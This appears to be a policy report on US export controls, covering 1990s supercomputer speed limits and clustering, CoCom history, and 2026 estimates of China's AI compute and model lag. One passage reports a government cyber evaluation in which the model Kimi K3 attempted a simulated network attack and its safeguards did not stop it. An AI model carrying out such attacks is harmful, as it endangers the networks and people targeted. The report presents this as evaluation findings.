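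The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which proposed a method for choosing the limit. It began with three conditions: some important military problems must need fast computers, hostile countries must have the scientists and armed forces to work on those problems, and governments must be able to control the machines. If any of these is false, the limit has no purpose or no effect.

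The researchers first looked for a lower bound, the speed below which control is impractical. They considered what Russia, China and India could build themselves and which Western machines had become too common to track. A computer was hard to control if it was small, sold in large numbers through many dealers, and easy for its owner to upgrade. The researchers allowed up to two years after a machine's launch for its market to mature. For mid-1995, they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS.

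The second step was to find the military uses that needed slightly more speed than that. Some weapons research and development needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, while uses such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles needed at least about 10,000. A limit above 7,000 would have allowed exports of machines fast enough for the first group, so the sensible range in 1995 was about 5,000 to 7,000, and a cautious government would have chosen a number near the bottom of it.

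The method resembles the rolling technical threshold, but officials can also use its second bound to decide when to drop the limit. A limit has no purpose once the lower bound has passed every military use worth protecting.

Goodman and colleagues expected that point to arrive soon. They forecast a lower bound of about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. Steady growth from their 1995 figure to 16,000 would be about a third a year, taking the bound past 7,000 in early 1997 and past 10,000 in 1998. They suspected that by the end of the decade most military uses would run on computers whose export could not be controlled, and they asked the government to recalculate both bounds at least every 12 months.

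### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

The policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers, with China, Russia and India in the third. Civilian buyers in the third tier could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. The civilian limit was the top of the Stanford range.

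The table shows how the limit for civilian buyers in China changed. The dates and figures come from GAO and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress. The entries for 1991 and 1994 are the speeds at which the supercomputer rules began to apply.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
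| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| By mid-2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years, doubling about every 13 months. By the usual rule of thumb, a chip's speed doubled every 18 months, so the limit rose faster than the technology it was supposed to follow. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, around the level that had required a licence in 1996.

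The limit also rose unevenly. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years after January 1996, despite advice to review it annually. If the Stanford forecast was right, the lower bound had reached about 14,000 by mid-1999, and the government had spent two years requiring licenses for machines it could not control. The government then raised the limit 27-fold in less than three years.

By then officials had changed how they chose the limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), in August 2000 they expected a new eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000, about 8 per cent higher. That margin is close to the 10 per cent in Moolenaar's SCALE Act, but officials in 2000 measured it against the mass market rather than against what China could make.

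The military half of the Stanford method had almost disappeared. Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, had repeated the study in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past", and that uses that met all three conditions were getting harder to find. They listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. A 1997 law required the President to report on all such uses whenever he raised the limit, but his August 2000 report covered 22 of them.

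Officials justified the increases by saying that faster machines had become "widely available" and "uncontrollable". GAO's 2000 testimony *Export Controls* objected that neither term was clearly defined and that neither appeared in law or regulation. Without clear definitions, outsiders could not check whether a new limit was too high or too low.

In January 2001 Clinton raised the limit to 85,000 and said he favoured ending the controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them, but the 1997 law prevented him from ending them. The Bush administration's increase to 190,000 reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A server with 32 Itanium processors could reach that speed.

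### Many slow machines in place of one fast one

The level of the limit might have mattered less than the fact that it applied to each computer separately. By the late 1990s, a buyer could get round it by linking many computers that needed no licence, a technique called clustering. A program divides a calculation into parts, sends one to each machine over a fast network, and collects the results.

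By May 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported this, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later confirmed it. That was two and a half times the limit officials set the following year. The fastest mass-market chip in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so in theory about 20 of them would add up to 70,000. A real cluster needed more, because its processors lost time waiting for each other's results.

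Clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. Much of the software was free, and computer science departments around the world taught the techniques. A research centre in India that the Commerce Department had put on its list of risky buyers was advertising a design based on clusters. A House committee led by Christopher Cox had already reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking slower machines.

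Livermore estimated that clusters ran at most a third as fast as the best purpose-built parallel computers. A limit on single machines could also still restrict calculations that are hard to divide among computers, including some that need an answer within moments on a battlefield. Clusters took a lot of manual work to run because they came without the scheduling software supplied with commercial supercomputers. Livermore's analysts doubted that this would trouble India or China, where skilled labour was cheap.

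GAO collected 12 ideas for repairing the system. One came close to a written, automatic lag. It would have required licences only for computers fast enough to enter the public list of the world's 500 most powerful machines, so the limit would have risen with the frontier without anyone having to set it. Another would have set the limit at a multiple of the speed of the newest mass-produced American chip and updated it every six months. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market, and one official objected that a sales index had nothing to do with national security.

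Neither index would have stopped clustering. The obvious remedy was to control the network equipment that links the machines, but that equipment was cheap and many countries made it. A Pentagon official suggested limiting how fast processors could access memory, which would have restricted specialised supercomputers but not ordinary ones. The January 2026 chip rule similarly uses memory bandwidth as one of its two technical limits. Clustering has since become a problem again with Chinese AI chips.

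### Whether the idea failed or its execution

Some of this evidence counts against a fixed lag. When a limit is pegged to the frontier, companies can argue for loosening it each time they release a product, but no similar event prompts anyone to argue for tightening it. The computer limit rose seven times and never fell. It was also published, numerical and based on commissioned research, which is most of what supporters of a lag ask for today. Even so, officials left it unchanged for three years and then raised it in a rush, and buyers could exceed it with uncontrolled parts.

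The chipmaking record is weaker evidence against a fixed lag, because it is hard to say that anyone tried one. Officials who denied having a lag could not be held to one, and the government had no agreed figure for how far behind China was. When the Defense Department disputed GAO's finding, it relied partly on a 2001 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that put China six to eight years behind. That study used data from 1997, before China had closed most of the gap. An official using those figures could have approved almost any machine, believing the lag was safe.

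Timing complicates both readings. China was the most generations behind in 1994–95, just as CoCom ended, and it began to catch up when foreign investment surged. A written rule in Washington would not have stopped other suppliers from selling. It might have shown officials sooner that they were starting to miss their target, but that is a smaller benefit than the rule's supporters would claim.

On balance, poor execution explains most of what went wrong with the controls on chipmaking equipment. The computer controls had a more basic flaw, which was that they limited the speed of each machine when buyers wanted total computing power. Measuring the lag better would not have fixed this. Neither would a cap on total computing power in 2000, because buyers could have assembled it from ordinary computers made all over the world.

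AI chips are different because very few companies make good ones and China cannot yet make enough. By the Stanford test, the H200 is still above the lower bound of controllability. The January 2026 rule also fixes part of the old design by capping the total performance sold as well as the speed of each chip. But BIS did not state in the rule how far behind China should be, so officials could again let the gap shrink without missing a published target.

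## How fast the gap is closing now

Chinese companies can get compute without a BIS licence by smuggling American chips, renting them in other countries, or buying chips made in China. Their models can also catch up faster than their hardware does. Each of these narrows the gap at its own rate, and analysts measure each with different data.

The American lead in total compute was still large in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is a lead of about 7.2 to 1, equivalent to roughly 17 months of growth if training compute grows fourfold a year.

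Most of the estimates below are in *H100-equivalents*, which measure a chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

### Smuggled chips

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent figure for smuggling. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If an H100 and its share of the server and network draw about 1.4 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.1 million H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 draws perhaps 1.9 kilowatts but does about 2.5 times the work, so 1.5 gigawatts of B200s would equal nearly 2 million H100s.

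Nanos and colleagues do not show how they reached 1.5 gigawatts. They track the supply chain and find that factories ship many more chips than data centres outside China appear to have installed. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so would chips stored in warehouses until a building or power connection is ready.

Published trade statistics point the same way. When a server made in Taiwan travels to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan because its customs officers note where goods were made. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

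That mismatch alone is weak evidence, since it also arises when a company legally ships ordinary servers through a third country, and the customs category covers both ordinary and AI servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore divide the value of the trade by the number of servers. The average for Indonesia and Malaysia is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, a price that only AI servers reach. The researchers put the trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026.

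Licensed H200s could account for part of the Taiwanese mismatch. They should not appear in trade from Malaysia or Indonesia, because the January rule requires them to ship from the United States. The statistics also miss a lot of smuggling. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source of smuggled chips is re-exports from the United States, which these figures do not fully capture.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to an earlier period and found a smaller amount. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

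Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines two methods, neither of which relies on trade data. The first scaled up reported cases of diversion, assuming that investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, and gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers inside China by their likely sales and gave 700,000. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest unknown is the detection rate, and Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

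| Estimate | Period | Amount smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | To December 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.1 to 2 million H100-equivalents |

The first three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended the figure from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Nanos and colleagues cover nearly a year more. Their total would fit with Epoch AI's if smugglers moved between about 400,000 and 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 159,000 in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025.

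Court cases give much smaller but firmer numbers. In one plea deal, the company Hao Global accounted for 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. The largest case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The only amount prosecutors explicitly say reached China is $510 million, but they also allege that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in all the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, including 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at the sites of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that had imported them.

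Chinese buyers also leave records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data. It identified three likely routes for chips to reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent most of the chips it was not allowed to buy. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, or 50 times the level at which the November rule requires a licence.

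China's total chip rentals are harder to count than smuggled chips, because cloud companies do not publish lists of customers by nationality. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 analysis, starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. It subtracts chips that went to China, to companies that do not rent out compute, and to the leading American AI developers. That leaves about 9 million available to rent, of which it estimates that China rents about 670,000, or 7 per cent. ChinaTalk's figure is closer to 1 million, which would be 11 per cent.

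These estimates depend on a small share of a large number, so an error of a few percentage points would mean hundreds of thousands of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* provides a rough check on the total. It adds up sources of supply, including rented chips, and gets about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. It also estimates that Chinese AI services need 2.8 million, though its author admits to a lot of guessing. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to identify their customers, because without those records the government cannot know how China uses American compute.

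Smuggling and renting have each shortened the United States' lead by a few months. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The 670,000 rented ones are another 3 per cent. The table assumes that Epoch AI's 10 per cent estimate of China's share includes smuggled chips but not rented ones.

| Chinese compute included | Share of world stock | American advantage | Lead in months |
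|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 7% | 10.3 to 1 | 20 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 10% | 7.2 to 1 | 17 |
| The same, plus smuggled and rented chips | 13% | 5.5 to 1 | 15 |

The November rule has already disrupted rentals, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, banks froze loans for related projects, and some data centres with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. Many Chinese customers had signed contracts for five to seven years, so a strictly enforced rule would take away compute they were counting on into the 2030s.

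### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast. The 2026 chips will equal 880,000 H100s in total computing power. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Across Epoch AI's forecast range, that share is at most 6 per cent.

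Huawei has nearly doubled its output partly by making a smaller chip. The 910C, its best chip in 2025, combined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC in Taiwan. The Ascend 950 uses two pieces of about 400 square millimetres, probably because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC ruins fewer small pieces than large ones. Its TPP is about 8,000, compared with 12,000 for the 910C. But the new chip supports an 8-bit number format that the 910C lacks, which is an advantage for training.

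Memory limits China's AI chip production more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated before 2026 that SMIC's advanced capacity would be 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of processor pieces. But each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which CXMT, China's main supplier, has only begun to make.

Huawei has coped by using three kinds of memory. Half of its 2026 chips, about 750,000, use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. About 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The remaining 510,000 or so use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would be around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

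In December 2025, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all" without foreign parts (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). The forecast partly supports him, since Huawei's remaining 910C production depends on imported memory. But he was arguing against H200 sales, and he did not anticipate how many weaker chips Huawei would make instead.

The gap per chip is also growing. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. The rated speed of Nvidia's best chip is now nearly seven times that of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. It doesn't expect Huawei to match the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024, until late 2028.

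Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese chipmakers produce less than Huawei. Cambricon, one of the larger ones, shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025.

Chinese production is therefore the slowest route to closing the gap in 2026. For newly made compute, its effect on the gap is close to zero or even negative. Huawei does a little better at running finished models, where memory speed matters more. On that measure, and with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

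### Large clusters of weaker chips

Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A CloudMatrix built from 910Cs has a total TPP of about 4.6 million, compared with 3.9 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300s. Huawei needs about five times as many chips to reach that total, as well as more space, cabling and power.

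Total TPP overstates what a large cluster can do, because the chips must constantly exchange results. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei plans to link 8,192 chips in its next system, too many for that design. Neighbouring chips will have fast connections, but data sent farther will pass through several shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could keep most of the traffic local, but Huawei has not published the figures outsiders need to judge how well the system works.

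The best evidence that such clusters can train a large model comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without going back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimated that the training took about 10²⁵ operations and would have occupied the cluster for about 33 days.

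Meituan's LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only about 48 billion of them for each word or part of a word. This cut the arithmetic to about a thirty-third of what using all of them would have needed. In outside tests, LongCat performed about as well as smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Meituan showed that the hardware works at this scale but did not reach the frontier with it.

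Chinese chips are further behind Nvidia's in training models than in running finished ones. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950s when running a model, close to the four-to-one ratio that DeepSeek's founder reportedly gave investors. For frontier training the ratio is eight or ten to one. A training run the size of Kimi K3's, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the newest Ascends, while the same number of GB300s could in theory finish it in five.

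Chinese developers could tolerate a 49-day run if that were the whole project, but the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's compute, and experiments use the rest. In 2026, Huawei will make only about 320,000 Ascend 950s with high-bandwidth memory, enough for six such clusters if nobody used them to serve customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

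The largest Ascend sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and needs 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. It has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Many comparisons use *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, and set them against closed ones. This roughly compares China with the United States, because the leading Chinese developers usually publish their models' parameters, while American companies usually keep their best models closed. A few American models are open, however.

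Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. When Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot first offered the model over the internet, the initial lag would have been 52 days.

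The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag for an earlier model. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of about two months.

| Measure | Chinese or open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November–December 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
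| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, as CAISI interpreted them | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

Epoch AI is the source of the last figure. CAISI's method explains much of the spread. Its analysts treat each model as a student sitting an exam and estimate two numbers, the model's ability θ and each question's difficulty δ, from this formula:

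probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

They then convert ability into a score on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. Both models answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly on three mathematics tests, so those tests did little to distinguish them. The difference came from harder and less familiar tests. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

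Developers can tune models to public tests, deliberately or not, and example questions can end up in training data. Tuning works less well for private tests, which developers have never seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private tests with nine public ones and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 on the public ones. A government estimating how much time it has should give more weight to private tests, because dangerous uses of a model rarely resemble public tests.

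The lag also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking when the British and American institutes that test AI models examined it soon after its July 2026 release. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. It never reached the most serious stage of attack in 41 software-hacking tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. But it completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

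After a Chinese developer releases a model, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind at its release. If Moonshot released the parameters on 27 July, as it had planned, and no other Chinese model overtook K3, the lag would have reached about 194 days just before K3.1 Pro arrived. K3.1 Pro then cut it to 64 days. An American developer that wants to delay a model has to guess when the lag will next fall.

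The gap on the popular Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed just as quickly. On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and ahead of the other American models listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). By early December it trailed the best closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New American releases widened the gap, but Artificial Analysis also sometimes changes the tests in the index, so the October and December figures may not be strictly comparable.

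These measures cover only released models. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, which would make the true lead longer. Chinese companies can hold models back too, though they usually have less reason to.

How fast the gap is closing depends heavily on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts the gap at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for the best open model in mid-2026, so the lead shrank by about four months a year. Raschka put DeepSeek-R1, released a month after V3, 130 days behind. Measuring from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a rate of little more than one month a year. CAISI sees no clear narrowing and describes the American lead as usually about eight months.

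All of these rates are far below the 14 to 21 months a year at which China caught up in chipmaking between 1997 and 2001, but the lead in models is also much smaller. If the gap closes by four months a year, an eight-month lead would last two years and a three-month lead would last nine months.

America's compute advantage can explain a lead about as long as the one CAISI found. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the first section's example with better methods, an advantage of 5.5 to 1 gives a lead of about eight months. The match may be a coincidence, since the growth rate is a rough assumption. The compute advantage alone doesn't explain the shorter leads on public tests.

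### Distillation

One possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The company that built the stronger model has already paid for the research that made the answers good.

Distillation needs very little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), for a total of 50 billion tokens. At $20 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, they would cost $1 million. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 35 trillion tokens, about 700 times as many, so training on the answers once would add almost nothing to the compute used.

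Chip controls cannot stop this, because the answers are text that any customer can download. An AI company can close suspicious accounts, hide its model's step-by-step reasoning, or keep its best model private, but each of these makes the product less useful or less profitable.

How much distillation has helped is disputed. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. Later that year, DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web data would have included AI-written text.

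Those who think distillation matters a great deal can point to how quickly Chinese models match new American ones and to gains that needed little new training. In mid-2026, DeepSeek improved the smaller version of V4 without changing its size or design. The company said that extra training after the main run put the smaller model well ahead of the original, larger V4 Pro on several tests of programming and AI agent work. A developer would use another model's answers at this late stage, but developers also use their own models' answers then, so the improvement does not show whose answers DeepSeek used.

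The alternative explanation is good engineering. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, and Cunningham estimates that its main training run needed about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that is short of chips has a strong incentive to find such savings, and American companies can copy them once they are published. Tuning for public tests could explain part of the rest.

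If compute alone implies a lead of about eight months and the public measures imply two to four, the difference is four to six months. Distillation, efficient design and tuning together account for that difference, so distillation has contributed at most that much on those tests. On CAISI's private tests, the lead is close to what compute alone implies. A distilled model learns mainly what its source can already do, so distillation helps a follower keep close much more than it helps it overtake.

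### Which routes each strategy would narrow

The two strategies act on these routes very differently, and neither narrows all of them.

| Route | Latest estimate | Would a fixed lag narrow it? | Would maximal denial narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 1.1 to 2 million by December 2026 | Partly, by giving buyers a legal alternative | Only with strong enforcement, since scarcity raises the reward for smuggling |
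| Rented chips | 670,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents before November 2026 | Only if the same limit covers rentals | Yes in large data centres, less so in small ones |
| Chinese chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents made in 2026 | Perhaps, by taking customers from Huawei | Yes, if it covers tools and memory and allies cooperate |
| Clusters of weaker chips | More than 50,000 Chinese chips in one training run | No, unless it also caps total compute | Partly, by limiting how many chips China has |
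| Distillation | At most a few months, on public tests | No | No |

A fixed lag would also give China another way to narrow the gap, through licensed chip sales. The choice between a fixed lag and maximal denial matters least for Chinese production, because a government could sell China older AI chips while still refusing the lithography machines and memory that Huawei needs. The Bucy task force recommended a similar distinction between products and manufacturing know-how in 1976. Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei, so loosening controls on it would probably narrow the gap faster than a modest number of H200 sales would.

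### The missing comparison

Measuring how much the controls achieved requires comparing today's lead with the lead that would exist if the United States had never restricted chips. Nobody can observe that second lead, and each side estimates it differently.

Supporters of strict controls usually assume that China would buy a certain number of American chips and calculate how much compute it would then have, as IFP did for the B30A and CFR for the H200.

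The same method gives an estimate of how much the controls have already added to the American lead. Before the 2022 controls, China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If it had acquired that share of the world's AI compute instead of 10 per cent, and everyone else had received proportionately less, the United States would have 59 per cent. Its advantage would be 2.3 to 1, a lead of seven months. The actual lead is about 17 months before counting rentals, so on this assumption the controls have added about ten months.

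The ten-month estimate is probably too high. American companies increased their AI spending so quickly after 2022 that China's share of sales would have fallen anyway. Chinese companies might also have bought less than they could, as they did with licensed chips in 2026. On the other hand, part of Huawei's output used foreign parts obtained despite the controls, so today's lead is smaller than it would be if the controls had been well enforced.

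Critics of the controls ask how much of Chinese industry's growth the controls caused. Chinese developers that cannot get Nvidia chips run more of their work on Huawei's, and they find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Epoch AI says this feedback loop could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but is still at an early stage. Chinese memory makers have also gained customers. Cunningham reports that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT in 2026, and concludes that controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers build models rather than whether they can.

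China had other reasons to build a chip industry, which weakens the critics' case. The government was spending heavily on it long before October 2022, and a worldwide shortage of memory would have helped CXMT under any American policy. Analysts overstate the effect of the controls if they attribute to them all of the industry's growth since 2022, or the entire American lead.

The ban on H20 sales between April and July 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment. China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s since 2024, or very roughly 50,000 a quarter. During the ban, sellers in China reportedly sold more than $1 billion of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Black-market demand at first appeared to fall when the ban was lifted, which suggests that some buyers had switched from legal chips to smuggled ones. But smuggling was already growing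 before the ban, and the H20's fast memory made it more useful for running models than its H100-equivalent count implies. The ban was also too short to affect what Huawei could make.

Supporters of the controls mostly measure the compute China lacks now, while critics worry about the compute it will make later. Both could be right, because the controls could lengthen the American lead in 2026 and shorten it in 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, against roughly 100 million from Nvidia in 2028. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's growth and Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, the American advantage in newly made compute would still be about 7 to 1.

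## Whether allies comply

Much of the American lead in new compute depends on goods that American companies do not make. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon build the lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers most want, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If these companies' governments allow sales that the United States blocks, American companies lose customers with little effect on China.

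Supporters of a fixed lag expect other governments to be more willing to enforce a modest, predictable limit than one with no end point. Supporters of maximal denial reply that only a few foreign firms matter and that American law already covers much of what they make.

### American aid and the early embargo

CoCom's members had signed no treaty and could act only unanimously, so the United States needed another way to secure their cooperation. At first it used aid. Western Europe received about $6.3 billion of American aid in 1949, when its trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc.

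By 1955 aid had fallen to 82 cents per dollar of trade, and more than three-quarters of it was military. As aid shrank and trade with the East grew, the threat to cut off aid weakened. The United States never carried it out. The law let the President continue aid if stopping it would harm American security, and American delegates approved exceptions in CoCom partly to avoid having to punish an ally. OTA could not tell whether the threat had deterred sales or whether officials had avoided confrontations.

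The allies' first collective retreat was over China. During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate committee to apply stricter limits to China and North Korea than to the Soviet Union. After the war this "China differential" was hard to defend, since the Soviet Union could buy the same goods and pass them on. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions, and the other members followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China until 1971, so for 14 years it denied China goods that its allies were selling.

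By 1979 West German officials had the opposite worry and told OTA that CoCom might fall apart if it treated China more gently than the Soviet Union. Members did loosen the limits for China in the mid-1980s, and CoCom survived.

### Exceptions

Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider requests for one-time sales of embargoed items. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives four years of outcomes.

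| Year | Requests | Refused | Share refused | Withdrawn | Pending | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 12 | 0.9% | 16 | 109 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 22 | 1.2% | 36 | 94 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 36 | 3.4% | 36 | 101 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 31 | 2.9% | 44 | 176 | 0 |

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. It also made the most requests. OTA puts the American share at about half, although its own figures for these four years give 42 per cent. American companies led the world in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the approved exceptions by value in 1977, so they had more exceptions to request. But the allies saw the United States blocking their sales while none of its own were blocked.

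The low refusal rate makes CoCom look weaker than it was. In 1976 members refused requests worth $24 million, while applicants withdrew requests worth $187 million, or 42 per cent of the total. Nearly all of the withdrawn value came from countries other than the United States. Some exporters probably gave up when they saw a refusal coming.

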